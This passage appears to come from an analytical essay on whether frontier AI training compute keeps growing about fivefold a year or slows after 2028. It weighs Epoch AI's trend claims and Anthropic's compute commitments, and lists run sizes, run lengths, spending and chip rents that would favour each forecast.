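In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". The best evidence for this is what companies have already committed to buy. Anthropic's contracts imply that its compute spending will roughly triple in the year to September 2027. The leading labs can also still take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that if training runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate by using more chips.

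In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr also offers a general argument for trusting the trend, observing that people usually doubt straight-line extrapolations at first and come to trust them after seeing them beat their own guesses. The post is mainly about what AI systems can do, and joelbkr thinks remarkable capabilities may arrive before a slowdown in compute has time to matter. Extrapolation has a mixed record for training compute. Superforecasters who doubted that spending would keep rising were wrong by a factor of eleven within about two years, but extending the trend from 2018 gave an error of a factor of a thousand within five years.

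### What would favor each forecast in 2027 and 2028

If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run by July 2027 would use about 1.3×10²⁸ FLOP. At 2.5× to 3× a year, it would use 3×10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷. These forecasts differ only three- to fourfold, so a single model in 2027 wouldn't show which growth rate is right. By mid-2028, the forecasts are about 6×10²⁸ and 1×10²⁸. A well-documented run above 5×10²⁸ FLOP by then would be strong evidence against Edelman's slowdown. If the largest known run were still near 10²⁸, that would be strong evidence for the slowdown, unless labs were keeping larger runs secret.

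The reported length of training runs would test her reasoning more directly. Frontier runs of three to six months in 2027 would fit it, while runs of nine months or more would not.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, just before growth slows, so a run of that size wouldn't refute it. Orders for later years would be better evidence. If developers in 2028 are paying for training systems that will cost several hundred billion dollars by 2030, the financial limit hasn't arrived, but it probably has if the largest planned systems stay near $140 billion.

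Anthropic's accounts could give an earlier sign. In the autumn of 2026, it had $69.8 billion in compute payments due over the following 12 months. If that figure is about $175 billion a year later, spending is growing 2.5× a year, as the 5× trend requires when runs also lengthen. About $105 billion would match the slow case. Either result could reflect Anthropic's own fortunes, so it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI or Google showed the same change.

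Chip rents would help identify the cause of a slowdown. If spending growth slows while rents keep rising, developers want more computers than the industry can supply. If rents fall instead, demand or financing has weakened, and extra factories and power stations wouldn't restore the old growth rate.
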